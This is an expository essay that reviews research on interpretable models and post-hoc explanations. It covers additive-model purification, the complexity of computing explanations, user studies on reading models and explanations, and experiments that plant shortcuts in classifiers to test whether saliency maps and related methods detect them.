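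Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, proposed choosing the drawing whose interaction contains only what no combination of individual curves can express. Their algorithm starts with the interaction as a grid of values. For the product, the row for $x_1=0$ averages 0 and the row for $x_1=1$ averages ½. The algorithm subtracts these averages from the rows and adds them to the curve for $x_1$. Then it does the same with the columns and the curve for $x_2$, and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. Finally, it moves the average of each curve into the constant. This produces the drawing with two rising curves, and the model's predictions don't change at any point.

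When Lengerich and colleagues purified additive models trained on real datasets, they found large differences between the original and purified curves, including contradictions. So an expert who had approved the original curves might have objected to the purified ones, although both represented the same model.

Purification gives a unique answer only after the analyst has chosen a population, because the averages depend on how common each value is. If each feature equals 1 for 90% of people instead of half, the purified curve for $x_1$ rises by 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the interaction almost vanishes for the typical person. Two banks could own identical models and publish different curves because their customers differ. This choice is similar to the choice of value function that Shapley attributions require, and the remedy is also to state the population next to the plot. The purified curves,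 the interaction and the constant still add up to the model's output for every input, whereas a list of attributions has to match it only for the case it explains.

Models that are truly different can also disagree. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared several algorithms for training additive models on real and simulated data. They found that equally accurate models could have different or even contradictory curves. Models that used only a few features sometimes missed patterns in the data and treated rare groups unfairly. On balance, they judged additive models built from trees the most trustworthy.

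This complicates Rudin's argument from the Rashomon set. If many of the equally accurate models are readable, they may give different explanations for the same borrowers, and accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. As with rankings of correlated features, this matters less to a bank describing its own model than to a researcher studying how debt affects default, who would have to compare several models before drawing a conclusion.

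### Which explanations are easy to compute

If readers often need a program to interpret a simple model correctly, it becomes important how hard the program's task is. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three types of model in these terms. For features that are each 0 or 1, they asked how the time to answer certain questions grows with the size of the model:

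| Question about one prediction | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Multilayer neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ features reverse it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Does a given set of features guarantee it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do some $k$ or fewer features guarantee it? | NP-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a positive result? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

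"Polynomial" means the time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Counterfactuals take little computation to find for simple models. In a tree, the program visits each leaf with the opposite prediction, counts how many of the applicant's features would have to change to reach it, and picks the leaf with the lowest count. In a linear classifier, it changes the feature that moves the score furthest towards the threshold, then the next, until the decision flips. There is no similarly simple method for a neural network, because its layers can encode an arbitrary logical puzzle, and deciding whether any input reverses the output may amount to solving that puzzle.

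The table supports the common view that networks are harder to explain than simple models, since every question is at least as hard to answer for a network as for the other two. It doesn't support a ranking of trees and linear models, because finding the smallest guarantee is easy for a linear classifier and hard for a tree, and the reverse is true for counting.

The NP-complete entry for trees refers to finding the smallest set of conditions that guarantees the output. The program that Izza and colleagues ran in a fraction of a second only removes superfluous conditions. It finds a set from which nothing can be dropped, but a different set might be smaller. In the example where both $x_1,x_3$ and $x_2,x_3,x_4$ guarantee the output, nothing can be dropped from either set, but only the first is the smallest. An applicant would usually be satisfied with either, since neither contains anything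 unnecessary.

These results describe how worst-case computation grows with model size, so they are of little use for judging any particular model. A network with a dozen units may be easier to analyze than a tree with a million leaves. The results also measure a computer's work, not a reader's.

Still, these results provide the best answer to the objection that readable models need explaining too. Izza and colleagues close their 2022 article by conceding much to the defenders of simple models. In their view, calling a tree interpretable is justified because a program can efficiently compute rigorous explanations of it, not because its paths are short. Such an explanation follows logically from the tree, so Rudin's fidelity objection does not apply to it. The refused applicant can be certain that her debt alone was enough for the refusal. LIME could not give her that certainty about a large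 ensemble, and Marques-Silva acknowledges that logical methods scale poorly to complex models.

These results therefore give some support to the defense of post-hoc explanation, but less than the papers' titles suggest. A bank that replaces its ensemble with a tree will still want software to explain the tree's decisions, even though the tree is readable. But the software will be exact and fast because the model is simple. Its guarantees also apply only to the model, so examining only the weights 1 and −1 cannot reveal that holiday spending has nothing to do with financial strain.

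## Experiments with people reading simple models and explanations

Theorems can show that a path in a decision tree contains superfluous conditions, or that a linear weight can mislead, but not how often readers make mistakes. To measure this, researchers give people a model or an explanation and a task with a right answer, such as predicting the model's output, noticing its errors or making a decision with its help. Many also ask participants how well they understand the model or how much they trust it. These ratings often don't match performance on the task, so ratings alone are weak evidence of what people have learned.

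### Running a small model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people online to work through small models by hand, which is Lipton's test of whether a model is simulatable. They analyzed the 930 who got a simple addition right and said they had really tried. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of three units. The researchers made up the data, using two to five features with names like "a" and "b", so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. The tree appeared as a diagram, and the other two models as worksheets of multiplications and additions.

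Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input. Then the researchers changed one feature and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet for redoing them. Someone who guessed would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
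|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

This ranking agrees with the usual view of which models people can read. On the changed input, people did no better with the network than by guessing. But they also did poorly with logistic regression. More than a third of participants got the wrong answer, even with at most five features and a worksheet to fill in, and logistic regression's small lead over the network on the original input could easily be due to chance.

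Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model on a given input. In their example tree, an input that ends five levels down takes 17 operations, and one that ends ten levels down takes 32. Participants took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy fell with the count for trees but showed no clear trend for the other two models, perhaps because those varied less in size. These results support Rudin's practice of penalizing large models and count against calling a tree readable without saying how deep it is.

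People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on one. No tree or regression in the experiment was that large, so the number of steps may have caused the failures, not the type of model. However, Slack and colleagues cite six studies by Lage and colleagues, with 150 people each, in which more complicated sets of rules slowed people down but did not significantly increase their errors.

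### Catching a clear model's mistakes

A loan officer rarely needs to run a model by hand, because a computer does it for her. Rudin's argument was that a readable model helps her to judge when the score has missed something. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a similar idea in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 laypeople, who estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The smaller version of the model used two features:

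$$\text{price in dollars}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000$$

The first experiment randomly split 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of the same apartments, and the four groups with a model saw the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price.

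People who could see the two-feature model's weights were much better at guessing its predictions. The reported test statistic implies that they outperformed the other groups by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 moderate. However, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Following the predictions would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments. Having a model improved people's estimates in all four groups.

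The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the formula priced it at about 1.5 million dollars because it adds the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The other apartment was a real listing with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the two-feature model overpriced it by 541,000 dollars. For this apartment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's. For both apartments, people with any model gave higher estimates than people with none, so hiding the weights did not prevent the overestimates, though it reduced them for the three-bathroom apartment.

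The later experiments changed the procedure to find out why. The last column below shows how much closer people stayed to the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment when they could see the weights. The figures are in standard deviations, converted from the reported test statistics, so they are approximate.

| Experiment | People | Change in procedure | Effect of seeing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
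| 1 | 1,250 | None | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | 0.01, not significant |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms | 0.00, not significant |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. This explanation fits the third experiment, where participants had already looked at each apartment without a model, and the fourth, where a warning removed the difference. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. Someone who can run the formula will expect an inflated prediction and may then stay close to that guess. But the fourth experiment dropped the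 guessing step, and the difference persisted without the warning, so anchoring on one's own guess cannot be the whole explanation.

This is the most direct evidence against Rudin's claim that readable models help people combine a score with their own knowledge. Three bathrooms are obviously odd in a one-bedroom apartment, yet in three of the four experiments, seeing the model's weights made people less likely to act on that oddity. The evidence is limited because the participants were laypeople who were paid a few dollars and used a single linear model. A bank employee who used the same scorecard every day might learn where it fails.

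Because the model was transparent, the researchers could also see that it put a large weight on bathrooms, and they used this to design apartments that would fool it. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Transparency therefore helped people looking for a fault in the model but hindered those pricing apartments. Biecek and Samek drew a similar line between developers and users when defending post-hoc explanations, whereas here it applies to a readable model.

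In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst of the four groups at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The weight on the total number of rooms was negative, to compensate for the weights on bedrooms and bathrooms, and the researchers suspect that participants may have taken it for an error. Suppressor variables are easy to misread in the same way.

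People's stated confidence in a model was a poor indicator of how much they relied on it. In the first experiment, people using the clear two-feature model rated their confidence in it 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people using the hidden eight-feature model did, but they did not rely on it more. The difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment.

### Predicting black boxes as well as trees

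Slack and colleagues found that people handled decision trees much better than neural networks. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, found no such advantage for readable models in a study that used real data and required no calculations by hand. They trained two types of readable model and two types of black box for each of two public policy problems: identifying Portuguese students at risk of failing, and estimating house values in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors know which homes to inspect. Some participants with a black box also saw SHAP explanations.

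Participants read the profile of a student or a house and predicted how the model would classify it. In another task, they also saw the model's output and named the feature that had contributed most to it. Each combination of policy problem and model type (black box or readable) had 160 observations. Participants' performance did not differ significantly between the two types, and their best average results on both tasks were with black boxes. A test of this size could easily miss a small difference, but the results are evidence against a large advantage for readable models on these tasks.

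Bell and colleagues traced part of the result to people misreading the tree diagram. When asked to name the most important feature, people often chose the one at the top, whether or not it mattered most, despite detailed instructions. This adds evidence of actual misreading to the proofs that superfluous conditions in a tree's path can mislead.

Extra information about a black box helped people only when it did not confuse them. SHAP explanations were most useful when the features behind a particular output differed a lot from those that mattered overall.

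The different tasks probably explain much of the contrast with Slack's experiment. Someone who knows about schools can often guess which students a model will flag, but that knowledge doesn't help with features called "a" and "b". Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it does it. That may be enough for a school administrator who wants to anticipate the output, but not for someone who needs to check the reasoning behind a decision, which is the situation Rudin has in mind.

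Post-hoc explanations can also make a model easier to predict. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected over 2,100 responses from people who tried to predict a model's output for a given input, or how the output would change if the input changed. LIME improved both kinds of prediction on tabular data. Explanations based on prototypes, or representative cases, improved predictions about changed inputs for both tabular data and text. These results support Hatherley and colleagues, who defended explanations because they help people predict a model's behavior. The LIME result also agrees with Bilodeau and colleagues' tests of LIME on tabular data.

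### Feeling informed about a refused loan

Bell's participants took the position of an official who uses a model, whereas John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked people to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros over 26 months. The 400 participants matched the French adult population in age and gender, and 100 saw each of the four versions of the refusal. One group got no explanation. Another got the complete points system behind the decision, a logistic regression with whole-number weights. The other two groups learned that a neural network had refused them. They received either the Shapley value of each feature or two counterfactuals, which gave the loan amount and the duration at which the answer would have changed.

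The regression and the network were about equally accurate. John-Mathews also picked an applicant whose post-hoc explanation was the same for both models, so that differences between the models would not distort the comparison.

Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 and then answered two test questions on each topic, for a score between 0 and 2:

| Topic and measure | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
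|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the algorithm: rating | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Which facts helped or hurt: test | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Knowing how to get the loan: rating | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| How to change the request: test | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Predicting other cases: rating | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Effect of other changes: test | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

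People in the Shapley group scored highest at identifying which facts had counted for or against the application, which is what Shapley values are meant to show, though they rated their understanding lower than the points group rated its own. They also felt more able to change their application successfully, but when tested on this they did no better than people who had no explanation.

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues predicts this failure, because an attribution does not show whether to raise or lower a feature. Common sense didn't help either, since the right answer was to ask for a larger loan, 3,500 euros, which few people would guess. The attributions did not correct people's wrong guesses, but they did make people more confident.

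The counterfactual group did better at changing the application, as expected, since its explanation gave two ways to do so. But it did significantly worse than the group without an explanation on questions about property and past loan approvals. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention away from everything they left out, and warns that companies could exploit this. It's unsurprising that the group learned nothing about features its explanation omitted, but harder to explain why it did worse than people who got no explanation. The result could also be chance, since it was one of 18 comparisons with the unexplained refusal and had a p-value of 0.02.

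The points system had the highest score on two of the three tests and the second highest on the other. This experiment supports Rudin more clearly than the others described here, because it compares a readable model directly with two post-hoc explanations and measures what people learned as well as what they said. But its results are preliminary and come from a single imaginary application with six features. People also got about a third of the questions wrong, even though they could see every point value.

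### Data scientists and over-trust

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can reply that their argument was mainly about developers, not laypeople. Data scientists might also read a model's weights and curves more carefully than participants paid to estimate apartment prices.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied whether two software packages helped data scientists find common problems in data and models. InterpretML fits additive models and plots their curves, while the standard SHAP package gives post-hoc explanations. The researchers observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. In a summary of the study, Jude (2020) reports that the data scientists tended to over-trust both tools. If so, replacing SHAP with a readable model would not by itself make developers more careful. But the study had no comparison group working without the tools, so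 it can't show that the tools made data scientists do worse.

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested 119 machine learning practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, in which people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A convincing plot may give them such an answer early and stop them from examining the data themselves.

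This result weakens the defenders' case more than any result about laypeople, because the tools were supposed to help practitioners. The tools may still contain useful information, since someone who studied the plots for longer might have found more. Whether explanations can expose a fault that researchers have planted is a separate question.

Experience may also make a difference. For *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists. They found that novices used these tools out of curiosity, while experts were more concerned with efficiency and caution. The study was small and didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether cautious experts avoid the errors seen in the 2024 experiment.

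### Whether explanations improve decisions

Most organizations that show explanations to staff hope that they will make better decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between options, such as whether a text was deceptive. He counted only the share of correct decisions, and expressed the differences between groups in standard deviations:

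| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation, against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

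Almost all of the benefit came from the prediction. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means the average person with a prediction and an explanation does better than about 70% of people who have neither. With a difference of 0.09, the average person who also has an explanation does better than only about 54% of people who have just the prediction.

Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example by checking whether its authors said how they assigned people to groups. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits. When he left out the high-risk studies, the estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles had also found a small effect that was not significant.

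The type of explanation made no clear difference. Attributions improved performance by 0.11 standard deviations and examples by 0.07, while counterfactuals lowered it by 0.02, and the gaps between these figures could be due to chance. A bank therefore has little reason to expect its staff to make better decisions if it replaces SHAP with counterfactuals.

A small average can hide larger effects in particular tasks, and some of Haag's studies reported clear gains or losses. An explanation can help only if it tells people something relevant that they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes this idea precise and applies it to two earlier experiments. When people tried to detect deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. When they judged whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion, explanations barely helped, because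 they added little to what readers could see for themselves.

By the paper's estimate, people who made full use of the information in the texts could have raised their accuracy by roughly 10% in the deception task and 15% in the sentiment task, compared with having only the prediction. So explanations failed in the sentiment task, where there was more to gain. An organization could do a similar calculation before paying for an explanation tool, to find out whether the explanations contain anything its staff could use.

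Some explanations make decisions worse. Haag describes an investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations changed how people weighed the available information, sometimes to their detriment. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well the system performed. In another experiment it reviews, people and AI together did better than the AI alone, but showing explanations did not help significantly more than showing the model's confidence in its prediction. A confidence score is a sensible baseline for judging explanations because it is much easier to produce than a faithful explanation.

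There is less evidence about experts than about laypeople. Herm (2023), in *Impact of explainable AI on cognitive load*, tested 271 prospective physicians. According to Haag, the participants classified medical images, and explanations of why the model gave a particular output were associated with less mental effort and better performance than explanations of how the model works in general or how to change its output. A short explanation of one output may therefore be better for a busy doctor than a fuller account of the model. That would be a problem for the view that more transparency is always better, but the participants were not yet practicing doctors, and the result compares types of explanation with each other, not with a prediction that has no explanation.

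The meta-analysis counts against defending post-hoc explanations on the grounds that they improve decisions, but it doesn't show that readable models would do better. Most of the explanations in it were post-hoc, and Haag leaves a comparison with interpretable models to future research. He also excluded studies in which people predict a model's output, so his results don't conflict with those that found LIME useful for such predictions. The apartment experiments are the closest equivalent for readable models, and in them, seeing the weights did not improve people's estimates of ordinary prices.

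## Experiments that plant a fault and test whether explanations reveal it

A developer can miss a fault because she reads an explanation carelessly, or because the explanation contains no sign of the fault. To separate these possibilities, researchers build faulty models on purpose. Normally nobody knows the correct explanation of a neural network's output, but researchers who have planted a fault know what an explanation should show.

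A researcher might plant a fault by pasting a hospital's tag onto the training x-rays of one group of patients, flipping some of the training labels, or resetting some of a trained network's weights. She then runs the same explanation method on the faulty model and on a sound one. If the two explanations look alike, the method can't reveal that fault. If they differ, she still has to find out whether a person would recognize the fault from the difference.

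### Saliency maps that survive the loss of the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, planted an extreme fault by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked down until nothing the network had learned was left. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images.

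Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it traces the gradient back through the network. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized, so they can't help anyone debug the weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained model.

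After the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their attributions stayed similar. But when they took positive and negative signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. A developer who judged the maps by eye could therefore have missed a change that a program would detect.

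These results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this time, because its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from the maps for a random network. The 2018 result still shows that guided backpropagation's maps can be insensitive to the network's weights on ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show that they always are.

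### Four kinds of defect

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) extended the design to defects that developers encounter in practice. They mostly used networks that distinguish birds from dogs, and measured how similar two maps were with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Defect | How they planted it | What the maps showed |
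|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Every bird on a sky background, every dog in a bamboo forest | Maps highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | 10% of training labels flipped | Maps of mislabeled images looked like those from a model with the right labels (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Lost weights | Layers of a trained network reset, from the top down | Guided backpropagation and related methods barely changed |
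| Unfamiliar inputs | Pictures of clothing given to networks trained on something else | Maps often looked normal, though the ranking of pixels was mostly unrelated |

The explanations revealed the shortcut most clearly. The network had learned it thoroughly, classifying 97% of empty backgrounds as "bird" or "dog" according to the scenery. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, but against a generous reference, which was each method's own map of the empty background. Against a plain mask of the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

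The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on a shortcut. With Integrated Gradients, both models had a median of 3. Participants firmly rejected the models with the other three defects, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Explanations are most needed when a model relies on a shortcut, because its predictions look right.

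### Shortcuts that the tester does not suspect

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew that the background was the fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the developer doesn't know. They planted three shortcuts in x-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each one marked a single class $j$. To confirm that a model $f$ had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched:

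$$\text{score}=\Pr\bigl[f(x\text{ with shortcut})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\bigr]$$

They called a model faulty if the score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and shortcut. Then they compared the maps of faulty and sound models. These are the average SSIM values for plain gradient maps with the hospital tag:

| Comparison | Hand x-rays | Knee x-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
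| Faulty model, tagged image, against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Sound model, tagged image, against the same mask | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Faulty against sound model, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

When the image contained the tag, both models' maps highlighted it, even though the sound model ignored the tag. On dogs, the sound model's map matched the tag slightly better than the faulty model's did. A developer who saw a highlighted tag could therefore easily mistake a sound model for a faulty one.

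The last row covers a developer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. The figures support this less firmly than the text suggests, because by the paper's own rule of thumb 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ. But a developer rarely has a sound copy of the model to compare against, and a map of an untagged image can't point to a tag. None of the map methods reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

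The study also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it produced fewer false alarms than the maps, but it can't test for a concept nobody has thought of.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated models as in the 2020 experiment. Half the conditions included a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings, where 5 means "definitely" recommend:

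| Shown with the predictions | Sound, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Sound, warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradient maps) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating by one point to 3, which suggests that they raised some doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a model with that rating might still be used in a hospital.

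*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing in its subtitle that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

### A shortcut that nobody had planted

The best evidence that explanations can expose an unsuspected shortcut comes from a shortcut that nobody planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) takes its name from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching people's reactions. The paper examines two classifiers for a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One is a neural network, and the other is an older type that feeds a long list of image statistics to a linear model. They were almost equally good at recognizing horses, with an average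 precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

The researchers explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the output score and passes it back through the layers, dividing each unit's share $R_j$ among the units $i$ that fed it:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. At the bottom layer, the shares form a heatmap of the pixels. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier no longer recognized a horse. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its prediction changed from "car" to "horse". No one had noticed the tag in the benchmark for almost a decade.

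They first saw the tag in individual heatmaps. Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps, so they developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones so that a person has only a few clusters to review. For horses it produced four clusters: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in portrait photographs, and a tag in landscape ones.

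SpRAy then found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they checked the heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so the software filled the borders by repeating the edge pixels. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue borders, which the network had learned to use. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected the network's output.

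This result is compatible with the 2022 experiment, in which the unsuspecting developer saw only images without the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran their method on the whole collection, which contained the shortcut. Developers should therefore generate explanations for the training data in bulk, not just for a few clean test images. Clustering works best when the shortcut is common and always in the same place, as the tag was.

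### Removing a shortcut

Members of the same group later repaired models in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, describe the resulting methods, called class artifact compensation. A program compares images with and without the artifact to find the direction in the network's internal activations that represents the artifact. One version then adds the component along this direction to the samples, another suppresses it, and a third retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to it.

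Delzer and Bender tested two of these methods and a third that uses explanations differently. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generates minimally changed images that would reverse the model's decision and adds them to the training data. They compared these three with two methods that use no explanations. One minimizes the error on the worst-affected group, and the other retrains only the last layer on a balanced sample. The researchers deliberately made the task hard by using little data and a very strong shortcut that also appeared in the validation images.

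The methods based on explanations generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. Bender also led the 2023 paper that introduced that method, so the test is not entirely independent. All the other methods needed labels marking which images contained the shortcut. SpRAy can supply these labels automatically, but it worked poorly when the shortcut was complex or when very few images lacked it.

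Having so few of these images also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose a developer has 200 validation images and only two of them break the link between tag and label. Classifying one more of the two correctly raises accuracy on them by 50 percentage points, so that accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between two repaired models.

### Detection rates in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies report higher detection rates, each on its own data. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, worked with sounds that naturally occur together. For example, they trained one classifier on applause that always came with laughter and another on applause without it. Their program masks parts of each recording to find the segments that most affect the classifier's output. Six audio models describe these segments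 in words, and a language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings.

The researchers tried five pairs of sounds, and the classifiers learned a shortcut from four of them. The program clearly identified three of these shortcuts, reporting "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". For birds with wind in the background it reported only "continuous sound", which would be a useful hint to someone who listened to the recordings. It named none of the five planted sounds for the classifiers trained without them. But it reported a "beep" and an "explosion" for ordinary applause, so a person still has to sort the real shortcuts from the bad descriptions.

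*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) planted shortcuts at single points in time series, such as sensor readings. Its method detected 79% of them and reported none in the unmodified datasets. In the datasets with shortcuts, it correctly identified 83% of the unaffected classes as unaffected.

Other new methods differ in how much the tester must know beforehand. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) locates shortcuts connected with sensitive attributes that the auditor has already named. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks for the part of the training images that caused a mistake, but its test uses pictures of ships to which the researchers have already added the suspicious patch. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) aims to work without such annotations. It combines the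 maps of a whole dataset and uses statistical tests to compare how different models rank image regions.

These rates can't be combined into an overall figure because the studies use different data and define success differently. The results suggest that searching a whole dataset for recurring patterns works better than giving someone a few maps, but none of the studies compared the two directly.

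### Debug the black box or replace it

Rudin (2019) addressed developers in *Don't debug your black box, replace it*, at a workshop on debugging machine learning models. She repeated her objection that an explanation can depend on different variables from the model, and added that it can leave people more confused than the black box alone would. She also said that interpretable models are easier to debate and debug. The maps that highlighted an irrelevant tag even though the model was sound are good evidence for her first point.

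Samek, who also worked on the horse study, and Biecek want developers to question readable models too. They warn that people wrongly assume a transparent model is free of bias. I think the developers' best argument is that replacing the model leaves the fault in the data. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, a readable model trained on them may learn the tag too.

However, a readable model would make the tag easier to find. Anyone who read the model would see a rule like "tag in the corner, therefore horse", even if they hadn't suspected it or looked at the right photographs. This is an advantage for rule lists and additive models on structured data, though the apartment experiments showed that people can look at a bad weight and not act on it. Readability helps less with photographs, because nobody can write a short list of rules about pixels. It doesn't help an outside auditor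 at all if the model belongs to someone else.

Adebayo has since moved closer to Rudin's position. He co-wrote *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in which the company Guide Labs builds interpretability into training.

### What a debugging step needs

The horse study shows what a successful debugging step requires. The developer first needs a hypothesis, such as "the classifier uses the tag". She may get it from a cluster of heatmaps or from knowing how the data was collected. She then needs attributions for images that contain the suspected shortcut, calculated for the class that the shortcut predicts. Adebayo and colleagues give this as a condition for confirming even a visible shortcut.

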